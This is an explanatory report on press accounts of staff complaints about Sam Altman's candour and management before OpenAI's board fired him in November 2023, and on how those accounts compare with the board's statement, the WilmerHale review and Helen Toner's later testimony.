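# Press reports of staff complaints about Sam Altman before his November 2023 firing

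## What happened in November 2023, and what reason did the board give?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's board dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. The directors gave a short explanation in an announcement that day, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Almost all the staff then threatened to resign, and late the following Tuesday the company announced that he would return. In December 2023 the Washington Post, Time and other outlets reported complaints from inside OpenAI about Altman's honesty and management. According to the Post, senior employees had taken such complaints to the board before it fired him.

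### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Training large AI models cost far more than it received in donations, so in 2019 it created a commercial company under the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which was 100 times their investment for the first round of backers, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors also signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's mission came first. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that surpasses people in most respects, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's board kept control, and only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time.

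This left the investors without a vote. Microsoft had committed some $13 billion by 2023 and had no seat on the board. The bylaws that the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, alongside OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), placed every activity of the corporation under the board's direction. They also made the directors the nonprofit's only members, so nobody outside the boardroom could vote them out. The members could remove any director at any time, "with or without cause", and could do it by signing a written consent, with no meeting and no prior notice. The 2017 text cannot be exactly the one in force six years later, since it allowed at most seven directors and the board had since grown to nine. But The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes the same power: a majority could add or remove directors, and the board was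 "answerable only to itself". (OpenAI has since reorganised. Under the arrangement of October 2025 that OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business a public benefit corporation.)

By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six. *CEO of the Year 2023*, a Time magazine profile of Altman (Bajekal, 2023), reported that the directors had argued over how to replace three departed colleagues. Three of the six worked at OpenAI. They were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors, who had jobs elsewhere and no financial stake in the company, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Removing Altman required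 four votes, so the independent directors needed one of the insiders, and Sutskever joined them.

### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever asked Altman to talk at noon the next day. Altman joined the video call and found every director there except Brockman. Bajekal writes that Sutskever told Altman the board was firing him and would announce it shortly. The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours.

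Few people knew about the firing in advance. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) cites Brockman's account that Murati was the only member of the management team who knew beforehand. Microsoft learned of the decision one minute before the announcement, and other investors found out from social media, according to a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald ran as *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023).

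On Saturday morning the board contacted Altman. He told Time that he took this as a request to come back, while people close to the board told the magazine that it was trying to steady the company before it fell apart. Talks lasted nearly 48 hours. Murati, whom the board had just promoted, and the rest of the leadership pressed for Altman's return. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research unit there, and Microsoft indicated that any OpenAI employee could follow them.

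Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduces in full the long post in which Shear set out his plans, at about one o'clock on Monday morning. He wrote that the board had handled the process and communications "very badly". His first plan for the next 30 days was to hire an independent investigator to look into everything that led up to the firing and write a full report. Shear, the board's own appointee, promised this inquiry before anyone had agreed to bring Altman back.

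Early that same Monday, Sutskever changed sides and posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Staff had pressed him to switch all weekend, and Bajekal adds that he had been through a tearful confrontation with Brockman's wife. He did not withdraw the charge against Altman in that sentence.

Sutskever also signed an open letter from employees to the board that circulated that day. Its signers threatened to leave for Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. They asked for two new lead independent directors and proposed Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Murati and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, also signed.

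Signature counts differ because the number rose through the day and reporters used different figures for the size of the staff. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that about 500 people had signed at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700. The latest and most exact count is 747 of 770 employees, or 97 per cent, by the end of Monday, from a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

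Employees could sign the letter to save the company, or a pending share sale, and still doubt Altman's candour, so the number of signatures doesn't prove that they had no quarrel with him. The letter was mostly about the board. Its signers objected to how the directors had acted, and InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their complaint that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. The share sale, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was due about a week after the firing, and some employees stood to earn millions from it. Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

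Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return, and by Wednesday the crisis was over. PBS (2023) reported that the new board had Taylor as chair, with former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo as members. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. The outgoing directors won some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat, and there would be an independent investigation, which Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) describes as covering both Altman's conduct and the events that led to his removal.

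OpenAI made Altman's return formal at the end of the month. In the messages it published then, Altman and Taylor both wrote of a review of "recent events", and neither said the review was about Altman's conduct. On 8 December Taylor added that the Special Committee, made up of himself and Summers, had chosen two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to carry out the review. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

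### The charge and its wording

In its announcement of 17 November, the candour statement, the board gave its reasons for firing Altman in two sentences. It wrote that, after a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that he was "not consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It added that it "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". Most of the announcement concerns Murati's qualifications and OpenAI's mission.

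The board specifically accused Altman of a lack of openness, but did not say whether he had lied or left things out. The word "consistently" suggests a pattern rather than a single episode. The clause about responsibilities explains why the pattern was grounds for dismissal. The independent directors took no part in OpenAI's daily work and depended on Altman for much of what they knew about it, so they could not supervise him if they could not rely on what he told them.

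In their statement, the directors gave no example of Altman being less than candid, and named no subject, date or document. They mentioned employees only to praise Murati and to note that Brockman would keep his job. They did not say whether staff had complained to them, or whether Altman's treatment of staff had played any part in the decision. The only people they said he had been less than candid with were themselves. Their silence about staff complaints does not mean there were none, since a board announcing a dismissal has reasons not to mention its informants.

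Over the next few days, several people tried to explain the decision further, mostly by ruling out reasons. On Saturday, after conversations with the board, Lightcap wrote to staff that neither "malfeasance" nor OpenAI's handling of its finances, business, safety, security or privacy had prompted the decision. He called it a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The full memo is in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap was not a director, though, and his account was second-hand; the decision had taken him by surprise. Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before he accepted the job, and that it had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety".

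The directors gave their fullest explanation in a memo to staff on Sunday night. All four signed it, including Sutskever, who announced his regret hours later. They wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company as their mandate required, and that he had "lost the trust of the board of directors". They again cited no incident, as the Deccan Herald points out.

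Time repeated the same phrase on 6 December. According to Bajekal, the board had said the problem was Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency", and not a dispute over the safety of OpenAI's products, the commercialisation of its technology or the pace of its research. Toner later gave a similar explanation, saying the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". The advocacy group Public Citizen quoted her in a letter to California's attorney general.

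This clarification bears on the reports of staff complaints because it added the word "behavior", which is broader than the "communications" of the original statement. How much broader depends on whether "in his interactions with the board" applies to both "behavior" and "lack of transparency", which is unclear from the memo. If it applies to both, the directors were still talking only about how Altman dealt with them. If it applies only to the lack of transparency, "behavior" could include his conduct towards anyone, including employees.

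The exclusions are also narrower than they look. The board's wording rules out a dispute over safety, but not a complaint about candour that involved safety. A director could agree entirely with a chief executive about how cautious to be and still object that he had misinformed the board about the company's safety precautions.

It is only partly clear why the directors said no more. People with knowledge of the proceedings told Time that legal and confidentiality reasons made it hard to share specifics. On the day of the firing, Fortune listed several theories from other people: that OpenAI had been spending more money than outsiders knew, that Altman's efforts to raise a separate venture fund were involved, and that supporters of the nonprofit had fallen out with those who favored profit. Ron Conway, an investor and a mentor of Altman's, told Time that the board had acted over "nitpicky,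 unfireable" offences. The public record could hardly confirm his claim and contained nothing from the directors that would refute it.

Altman wrote of "real misunderstandings" between himself and members of the board and welcomed the review. OpenAI told Time that it could not disclose details until the review was complete. When the first reports of staff complaints appeared in December, nearly three weeks after the firing, the directors had publicly said what kind of fault they found in Altman but had not given an example.

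## What did the December 2023 reports say, and did they fit the board's statement?

Within a few days in December 2023, Time, the Washington Post, Bloomberg and the New York Times all reported that people inside OpenAI had taken concerns about Altman to the directors. The reports differed on what those people had complained about and how much the complaints had mattered.

### What employees reportedly told the board

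Time published first, on 6 December. Bajekal and a colleague interviewed more than 20 people from Altman's circle, including current and former employees and several senior executives. Four people who had worked with Altman called him slippery and said he sometimes misled or deceived others. Two people with knowledge of the board's proceedings said he was skilled at manipulating people and had repeatedly received feedback that he was sometimes dishonest, letting people believe he agreed with them when he did not. They saw this as part of an attempt to gather power, though one added that he was "not an evil genius" and cared about OpenAI's mission.

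That feedback could have come from anyone, so it does not establish that staff complained to the board. But Bajekal reports such complaints much later in the article, in a passage on why the directors misjudged the reaction to the firing. Two people familiar with the board's thinking said that senior OpenAI leaders had approached the directors with various concerns about Altman's behaviour and its effect on the company's culture. These concerns had informed the decision to remove him. Time gave no example of what the leaders had said. OpenAI told the magazine that it continued "to stand behind Sam".

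The Washington Post gave much more detail late on Friday 8 December, in a story by Nitasha Tiku. The account here is second-hand, based on long excerpts in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Leaders Warned of Abusive Behavior before Sam Altman’s Firing* (2023) and Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*, and on a short summary in The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster*.

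Two people familiar with the board's thinking told the Post that a small number of senior leaders, including key figures and managers of large teams, had gone to the board that autumn. They alleged that Altman had been psychologically abusive, had set employees against each other in unhealthy ways, and had created "pockets of chaos and delays". Several employees also told the board that they feared retaliation. One said that after they gave Altman critical feedback, he became hostile and undermined them within their own team.

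According to the two sources, the charge of abuse came from employees. The directors did not use that language themselves, and the excerpts quote no employee directly. The sources said the complaints led the board to review Altman's conduct. The Daily Beast calls this an investigation, which sounds more formal than the Post's "review". The directors weighed the devotion Altman inspired in parts of the company against the risk of losing key leaders who found dealing with him "highly toxic". The sources called the complaints a major factor in the firing. The excerpts quote Altman only from his post about "real misunderstandings" with directors, which he wrote at the end of November, before the allegation of abuse was public.

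Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) appeared the same Friday and credited the Post with earlier details of the unrest. One person familiar with the directors' thinking said the board had heard from some senior executives who "had issues with Altman". The person said employees had approached directors warily because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. Bloomberg did not repeat the allegation of abuse. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation, and described him as a chief executive "open to different points of view". The spokesperson did not deny in the statement that executives had complained.

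The New York Times interviewed more than 25 people for a long reconstruction of the crisis, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. The article reports in a single sentence, without a source or details, that other employees had also complained to the board about Altman's behaviour. That sentence follows a passage on Sutskever, who, according to two people, believed that Altman was bad-mouthing the board to OpenAI's executives.

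The New York Times had already reported an earlier attempt to remove Altman, in a passage that Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted on his blog in November. According to the newspaper's three sources, a senior scientist and other researchers went to the board in 2021 to try to push Altman out, and left when they failed. The scientist went on to form Anthropic, now a rival company. If the sources were right, the 2023 complaints were at least the second time that staff had gone to the board about Altman.

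### The dispute over Toner's paper

The directors also had their own grievance, over a research paper that Toner co-wrote and her employer, the Georgetown think tank CSET, published in October 2023. According to CSET's summary, the paper was about how governments and companies can use "costly signals" to make their intentions on AI believable. These are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if they back down. One of the three case studies covered how private companies release large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for delaying a product and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur.

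Altman called Toner and told her the paper could cause problems. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI at the time. A source told Bloomberg that Altman feared regulators would take criticism from a director as a sign of deeper trouble. Toner offered to write to the rest of the board, and Altman accepted. He later emailed OpenAI's executives to say he had reprimanded her.

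The directors objected mainly to what Altman did after telling Toner he disliked her paper. According to people with knowledge of the conversations, he called other board members and said that McCauley wanted Toner removed. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". Bloomberg reported that Altman quoted McCauley as saying, "Helen's obviously got to go." Bajekal tells the same story without naming McCauley. An OpenAI spokesperson told both Bloomberg and the New York Times that the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection", but neither outlet printed Altman's own version.

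People familiar with the talks over his return told Bloomberg that Altman had offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The offer casts doubt on the denial, although he might have offered an apology he didn't think he owed to get his job back. The directors worried that an apology for one incident would make it look like the whole reason for the firing. Time's sources also said that the Toner episode was one of several and had not prompted the decision. The New York Times describes another possible episode. In September, Altman met investors in the Middle East about a project to make AI chips, and three people said the board was concerned that he wasn't sharing all his plans.

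### The letter about an AI discovery

A different story had circulated in November, in which staff warned the board mainly about technology rather than how Altman treated people. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said several researchers had written to the directors about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The report linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced Q-Star), a model that could solve math problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff who reportedly wrote it did not respond.

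Reuters soon softened its claim about the letter. In an early version, which NDTV carried, Reuters called the letter "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman". In the later version, it called the letter and the discovery "key developments" before the firing. Both versions listed the letter among other grievances.

Other outlets then contradicted the story. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) reports that Reuters published late on Wednesday 22 November, and by the next morning The Verge had a source who said the board never received such a letter. The Verge had one source to Reuters' two, as the technology blog Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger, a news site, that no letter had arrived and it was unclear whether anyone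 had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and a letter in a message to staff. A company spokesperson replied that the message, from Murati, only alerted employees to media stories and did not comment on their accuracy, so the letter's existence is still in doubt. Toner told the Wall Street Journal on 7 December that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, Fortune (2023) reported. The following year she disputed that a technical advance had frightened the board, according to Fortune (2024). The letter is poor evidence for the December reports, and doubts about it do not count against them, because the allegations are different.

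### Who the sources were

Time and the Post each cited two people familiar with the directors' thinking for the claim that staff complained to the board that autumn, and Bloomberg cited one such person. The New York Times gave no source for the claim. Nobody outside the newsrooms can tell whether Time, the Post and Bloomberg spoke to five people or to the same two, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

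A person "familiar with the board's thinking" might be a director, an adviser or a friend, any of whom would probably want the directors to look reasonable. The directors had just lost a public fight in which Conway called them "reckless and irresponsible", and it helped their case if senior staff had come to them for help. They had little chance to make that case openly, because OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said about the removal, The New York Times reports. The sources therefore had a motive to describe the complaints in a way that favored the board, but this is not evidence that they invented the complaints.

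The reports did not name the complainants. A reader in December 2023 could not tell how many people a "small number" was, or whether any of them had a quarrel with Altman on other grounds, as Sutskever did. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's responsibilities had shrunk in October, and the New York Times reported that Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight. Two people said he then told directors that he might quit, which his lawyer called "categorically false". The other complainants may have had no such grievance, but the reports gave readers no way to check.

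The sources are more credible because they conceded points that did not help the directors, which people inventing a justification afterwards would probably have left out. They said that the board members had not spoken of abuse themselves and had misjudged the staff, and that the dispute over Toner, the most vivid story against Altman, was not the reason for the firing.

The four people Time cites who had worked with Altman are the most likely to be independent witnesses, since Bajekal does not describe them as close to the board. They support the charge of deceptiveness, but Time does not cite them for the charge of abuse or for the claim that anyone went to the directors. They may still overlap with the other sources, because directors had worked with Altman too.

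### Mistreating staff and misleading directors

In their statement, the directors accused Altman only of a lack of candour with them. The employees' complaints, as the Post reported them, were mostly about how he treated staff. A chief executive can bully his staff and still be candid with his board. If the complaints were a major factor in the firing, the directors left that factor out of their explanation.

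The reports suggest how the two charges might be connected. Several directors believed that Altman had lied to them about one another while trying to remove Toner. They then heard from managers who said he set employees against each other. According to the Post, as excerpted by eDiscovery Today, these complaints resembled some of the directors' own dealings with Altman over the years, and the directors were already debating whether they could hold him to account. On this reading, the complaints corroborated a suspicion the board already had. Time's description of Altman feigning agreement would apply equally to his dealings with staff and directors.

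The Post's sources also said the firing came at least partly from a sense that Altman's behaviour would make it impossible for the board to oversee him, which is close to the candour statement's clause about the board's responsibilities. The fear of retaliation matters more here than the alleged abuse, because if Altman misled the independent directors and employees were too frightened to talk, the directors would have had few other people to ask.

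The directors' own grievances fit the statement more directly. The New York Times reported that on the afternoon of the firing, they told about 15 executives that Altman had lied to the board and that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. This was blunter than "not consistently candid", which could cover omissions as well as lies. Altman's alleged comment about McCauley would be a lie, and withholding part of his plans for the chip project would be an omission, but neither involves mistreating staff.

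How much the complaints add to the board's statement depends on which outlet described their role correctly. Bloomberg's sources said the firing followed months of worry about Altman's manoeuvring and lack of transparency, and one said that directors had begun to discuss removing him earlier in the autumn. On that account, the board might have acted even if no employee had complained. The Post's sources gave the complaints a larger role, saying they had prompted the review of Altman's conduct. That review may be the "deliberative review process" mentioned in the candour statement. If so, the directors told the public about the review without saying what had prompted it.

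### If nearly everyone wanted Altman back

The obvious objection is that 747 of 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned, which they seem unlikely to have done if he had abused them. The objection became stronger when OpenAI told Bloomberg that its senior leadership team had been unanimous, because the complaints had supposedly come from senior leaders.

Reporters offered two answers, the first of which was pressure from colleagues. In the passage that Slashdot quotes, the Post reported that people identified as current employees described "intense peer pressure" to sign. Some had posted on Blind, an anonymous app that requires a work email address. The address is some evidence that a person works at OpenAI, but not that their account is accurate, and the passage does not include the number of such posts.

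The second answer was money. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the purchase of employees' shares, had not yet wired the money, and that Altman's absence could jeopardise the deal.

Both answers explain why someone with doubts about Altman might have signed anyway. They don't establish how many signers had doubts, because people who admired him also had shares to sell and colleagues watching them. At least one signer, Sutskever, had acted on his doubts by voting to dismiss Altman days earlier. In early December he posted that the phrase "the beatings will continue until morale improves" applied more often than it should. He quickly deleted the post and did not say whom he meant.

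The numbers also weaken the objection. A "small number" of senior leaders and "several" other employees might be a dozen people in a company of 770, and all of them could have complained while hundreds of others sincerely wanted Altman back. OpenAI had more than doubled in size after releasing ChatGPT, so many of the signers were fairly new and may hardly have dealt with him. They also had not seen the board's evidence against him, as they complained in the letter.

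The senior leaders' behavior is harder to explain. The fear of retaliation that the Post and Bloomberg reported would have given a complainant a strong reason to join the campaign once Altman looked likely to return, since anyone who held back would stand out. Or a manager might have complained in the hope that the directors would restrain Altman without dismissing him, and been appalled when they fired him overnight and put the company at risk. In December 2023, no public evidence showed which explanation was right or ruled out that the sources had exaggerated the complaints.

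The directors seem to have taken the complaints as a sign of wider discontent. Time's sources said the board had reason to believe that the executive team would respond differently, and Bloomberg's sources said it had not expected so many employees to rally to Altman so quickly. If the directors were relying on what senior leaders had told them privately, they overestimated how much those leaders would support them publicly.

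## What did the WilmerHale review say about the complaints?

WilmerHale's lawyers could question the people reporters had left unnamed and read the documents behind the allegations. OpenAI announced the end of their review on 8 March 2024 and published a summary. The summary is about 400 words long, roughly half of them findings, and never contains the word "complaint".

### How the lawyers worked and what they put in writing

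The Special Committee retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, the day the Post published the allegation of psychological abuse. Its two members, Taylor and Summers, interviewed several leading law firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, according to an announcement quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical essay posted on an online forum. OpenAI wrote that the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, executives and other witnesses. Many employees cooperated, and the lawyers briefed the committee several times on their progress and conclusions.

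Neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in the firing. They later wrote that the outgoing directors, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to join the board, though the employee letter had proposed Taylor as a director, which might suggest that Altman's supporters wanted him. Both men did have a reason to hope for a mild result, because Altman was already back at work and a finding against him could have set off another staff revolt.

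In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss it in a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. Tech Brew, summarising the article, reported that the WilmerHale inquiry had not produced a written report. In a Decoder interview that month, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that the lawyers gave their findings only in oral briefings and that the only thing made public was a release of about 800 words. OpenAI's whole announcement, including the biographies of its new directors, is about that long.

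OpenAI's own wording fits this, since the company referred to briefings and "findings" but never to a report. Shear, during his few days in charge, had promised an investigator who would write a full report. When Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had not released the investigation report, they seem to have been asking for a document that did not exist. The forum essay defends OpenAI by saying that companies do not usually publish internal investigations. That is a fair answer to a charge of secrecy, but it doesn't explain why the lawyers would write nothing down. Without a report, even a later director of OpenAI has no full account to check the summary against.

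*An OA update*, a weaker source, is a forum post written as the review was ending. It relays an unattributed claim that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality and were looking narrowly at the firing. If they offered no confidentiality, employees who feared retaliation had good reason to hold back. The claim that they looked only narrowly at the firing is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the lawyers also examined issues they had identified themselves.

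### The findings

WilmerHale concluded that the candour statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The finding means that the directors told the public their real reason for firing Altman, which was that they had come to believe he was not candid with them. This counts against the theories that the charge was a cover for something else, but it doesn't settle whether the directors' belief was correct.

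The lawyers traced the firing to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the prior board. They ruled out as causes any concerns about safety or security, the speed of OpenAI's research, its finances, and what it had told investors, customers and business partners. Most of this repeated what Lightcap and the directors had said in November. Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI did not explain what caused the loss of trust. The quoted phrase also assigns no blame, since trust can break down because one person lies or because the other is too suspicious.

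WilmerHale also found that the directors believed firing Altman would "mitigate internal management challenges" and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. This matches the December reports that the board had misjudged the staff.

WilmerHale was most critical of how the directors fired Altman. It found that they acted on an "abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no warning, made no full inquiry and did not let Altman answer their concerns. This seems to conflict with the board's statement about Altman's candour, which WilmerHale called accurate and which described a "deliberative review process". Both can be true if the directors spent weeks discussing what people had told them without investigating it.

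WilmerHale found that the prior board had acted within its "broad discretion" when it fired Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

### Where the complaints surface

The closest OpenAI came to mentioning the complaints was a single clause saying that WilmerHale had evaluated management and governance problems "brought to the prior Board's attention". OpenAI published this and the finding about "internal management challenges" even though it had every reason to play such problems down. Together, they support part of what the Post and Time reported, namely that somebody had raised management problems with the directors and that the directors thought removing Altman would help.

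OpenAI did not say who had raised the issues, what they were, or what the lawyers concluded after evaluating them. The issues could have been raised by the managers of large teams whom the Post described, or by Sutskever, who was himself a director. "Management" could refer to bullying or merely to slow decisions and rival teams. The summary contains no finding, for or against Altman, on abuse, retaliation or setting employees against each other.

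The review's reference to management challenges is relevant to the gap between the board's 17 November statement about candour and the December reports of staff complaints. If the directors hoped the firing would ease management problems, they had a purpose they did not mention in that statement. WilmerHale called the statement accurate, which does not mean it was complete.

OpenAI announced several board decisions along with the summary. Altman rejoined the board, as did three new members: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and added committees. It also created a whistleblower hotline to let all employees and contractors report concerns anonymously.

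The hotline is the measure most closely related to the complaints, because its anonymity would protect employees like those who, according to the Post, had been afraid to criticise Altman. However, OpenAI did not connect the hotline to any complaint, and a company can set one up without believing that anyone has suffered retaliation. OpenAI also did not say who would receive the reports, which matters when a report is about the chief executive.

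### Did the review clear Altman or vindicate the board?

Some early coverage treated the result as an acquittal. Bloomberg Law ran the headline *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), although the article's first sentence says only that the inquiry cleared him of wrongdoing that would have "mandated" his dismissal. WilmerHale could have reached that conclusion even if it found that Altman had misled his directors, provided that doing so did not mandate dismissal. Reading the result as a finding that he did not lie assumes that lying to a board would always require dismissal. OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "mandate". The forum essay takes the word to mean a legal requirement, but its author, who is not a lawyer, could not determine whether lies of the kind alleged would meet that standard.

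The behaviour of the people who knew the findings is better evidence for Altman. The essay argues that the new board would have fired him if the lawyers had uncovered something egregious, and it counts at least five directors who read the report and kept him. That count is too high if there was no report to read, and three of the five joined the board only on the day of the announcement. But Taylor said "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. If he was speaking for the whole board, that included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman four months earlier. This makes a very grave finding unlikely, but a less serious one is still possible, because directors might well keep a chief executive they knew to be evasive when nearly all his staff had threatened to leave with him.

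WilmerHale found that the board's statement was accurate and that firing Altman was within the board's discretion but not required. The first two findings are the basis for the claim that the review vindicated the board, but they don't establish that the decision was justified, because a board with such wide powers can make a poor decision without exceeding them. Gerut goes too far in the other direction, writing that the review absolved the board while also finding that it "should not have fired Altman". The board may still have had good reason to fire him, even though it did not have to.

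Conduct can give a board some grounds to act without forcing it to. The disputed allegations, that Altman misled directors and mistreated staff, could describe conduct of that kind, but OpenAI did not say in its summary how much reason, if any, they gave the board to act.

### Toner's account and the new board's reply

Toner said little in public while the review was under way. In May 2024 she gave the podcast The TED AI Show her first long interview about the firing. She said Altman had for years kept the board from doing its job by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She gave four examples but could not share them all.

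Toner's best-known example was that the directors had learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Altman answered in an interview that the launch was a low-key research release and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reports that Taylor and Summers made a similar point in The Economist, adding that the underlying model had already been available for more than eight months. These replies explain why nobody thought the launch was important, but in them neither Altman nor Taylor and Summers disputed that the directors found out from Twitter. The forum essay accepts Toner's claim but finds no clear misconduct unless the board had told Altman to give notice of such releases, and nobody has produced such a rule.

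Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI had said in February 2024 that it put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start, that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no personal financial interest in it. This addresses whether he stood to profit, but not Toner's complaint that he had not told the directors. Her word "constantly" is harder to support from public sources. The essay's search for a public statement by Altman that he had no financial interest in OpenAI found only narrower ones, such as his remark to a Senate hearing, "I have no equity in OpenAI." She may have meant what he told the board in private.

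Her third example could be the most serious, but it was the least detailed. She said Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked. She did not name a process or give a date. Her last example was the dispute over her paper, in which she said Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out. Newspapers had previously attributed that charge to anonymous sources. Toner said this happened in late October, when the directors were already talking seriously about firing him. Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection.

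The programme sent Altman a transcript and invited him to respond, but Taylor replied instead. He said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", and he cited WilmerHale's finding that the board's decision had not been about safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to outsiders. He also said that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return. He did not call any of Toner's examples false. Toner had said that the directors could not believe what Altman told them, not that they fired him over any of the matters on Taylor's list. WilmerHale's finding of a "loss of trust" supports her account of the cause, but not her view of who was to blame.

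The Economist article by Taylor and Summers has the same weakness. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called its core a straw man, because it rebutted a claim about safety that the prior board had never made and passed over candour. He is right about how they used the review, but they did also address candour. They wrote that over the previous six months Altman had been "highly forthcoming" with them on everything relevant and "consistently collegial" towards his managers. This is first-hand testimony from two people who had worked closely with him, but it is weak evidence about how he behaved in 2023. It covers the period after his return, when he had just lost his job over an alleged lack of candour and, for the first three months, lawyers were examining his record.

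At least one of Toner's claims did not stand up well. She repeated press reports that Altman had been "fired" from his earlier job running Y Combinator, the start-up investor. Paul Graham, its co-founder, replied that this was untrue. He said Y Combinator had told Altman to choose between it and OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. The mistake is a reason to be careful with what Toner relays from others, but less of a reason to doubt her account of meetings she attended.

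In conversations held mostly in October 2023, she said, two executives told her and the other directors about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They said they could not trust him, described a "toxic atmosphere" and used the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence, or that he would change. They also sent screenshots and other documentation of him "lying and being manipulative". The directors discussed this for several weeks and decided to replace him.

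Business Insider reports that shortly before the interview came out, Toner and McCauley had made similar charges under their own names in an Economist article that referred to "a toxic culture of lying" and psychologically abusive behaviour. Two former directors had now said openly what the Post had reported from anonymous sources. Toner may have been one of those sources, so her account may not be independent confirmation. By her account, the directors had distrusted Altman for years and had been trying to improve how the board worked before the executives' reports led them to decide to fire him.

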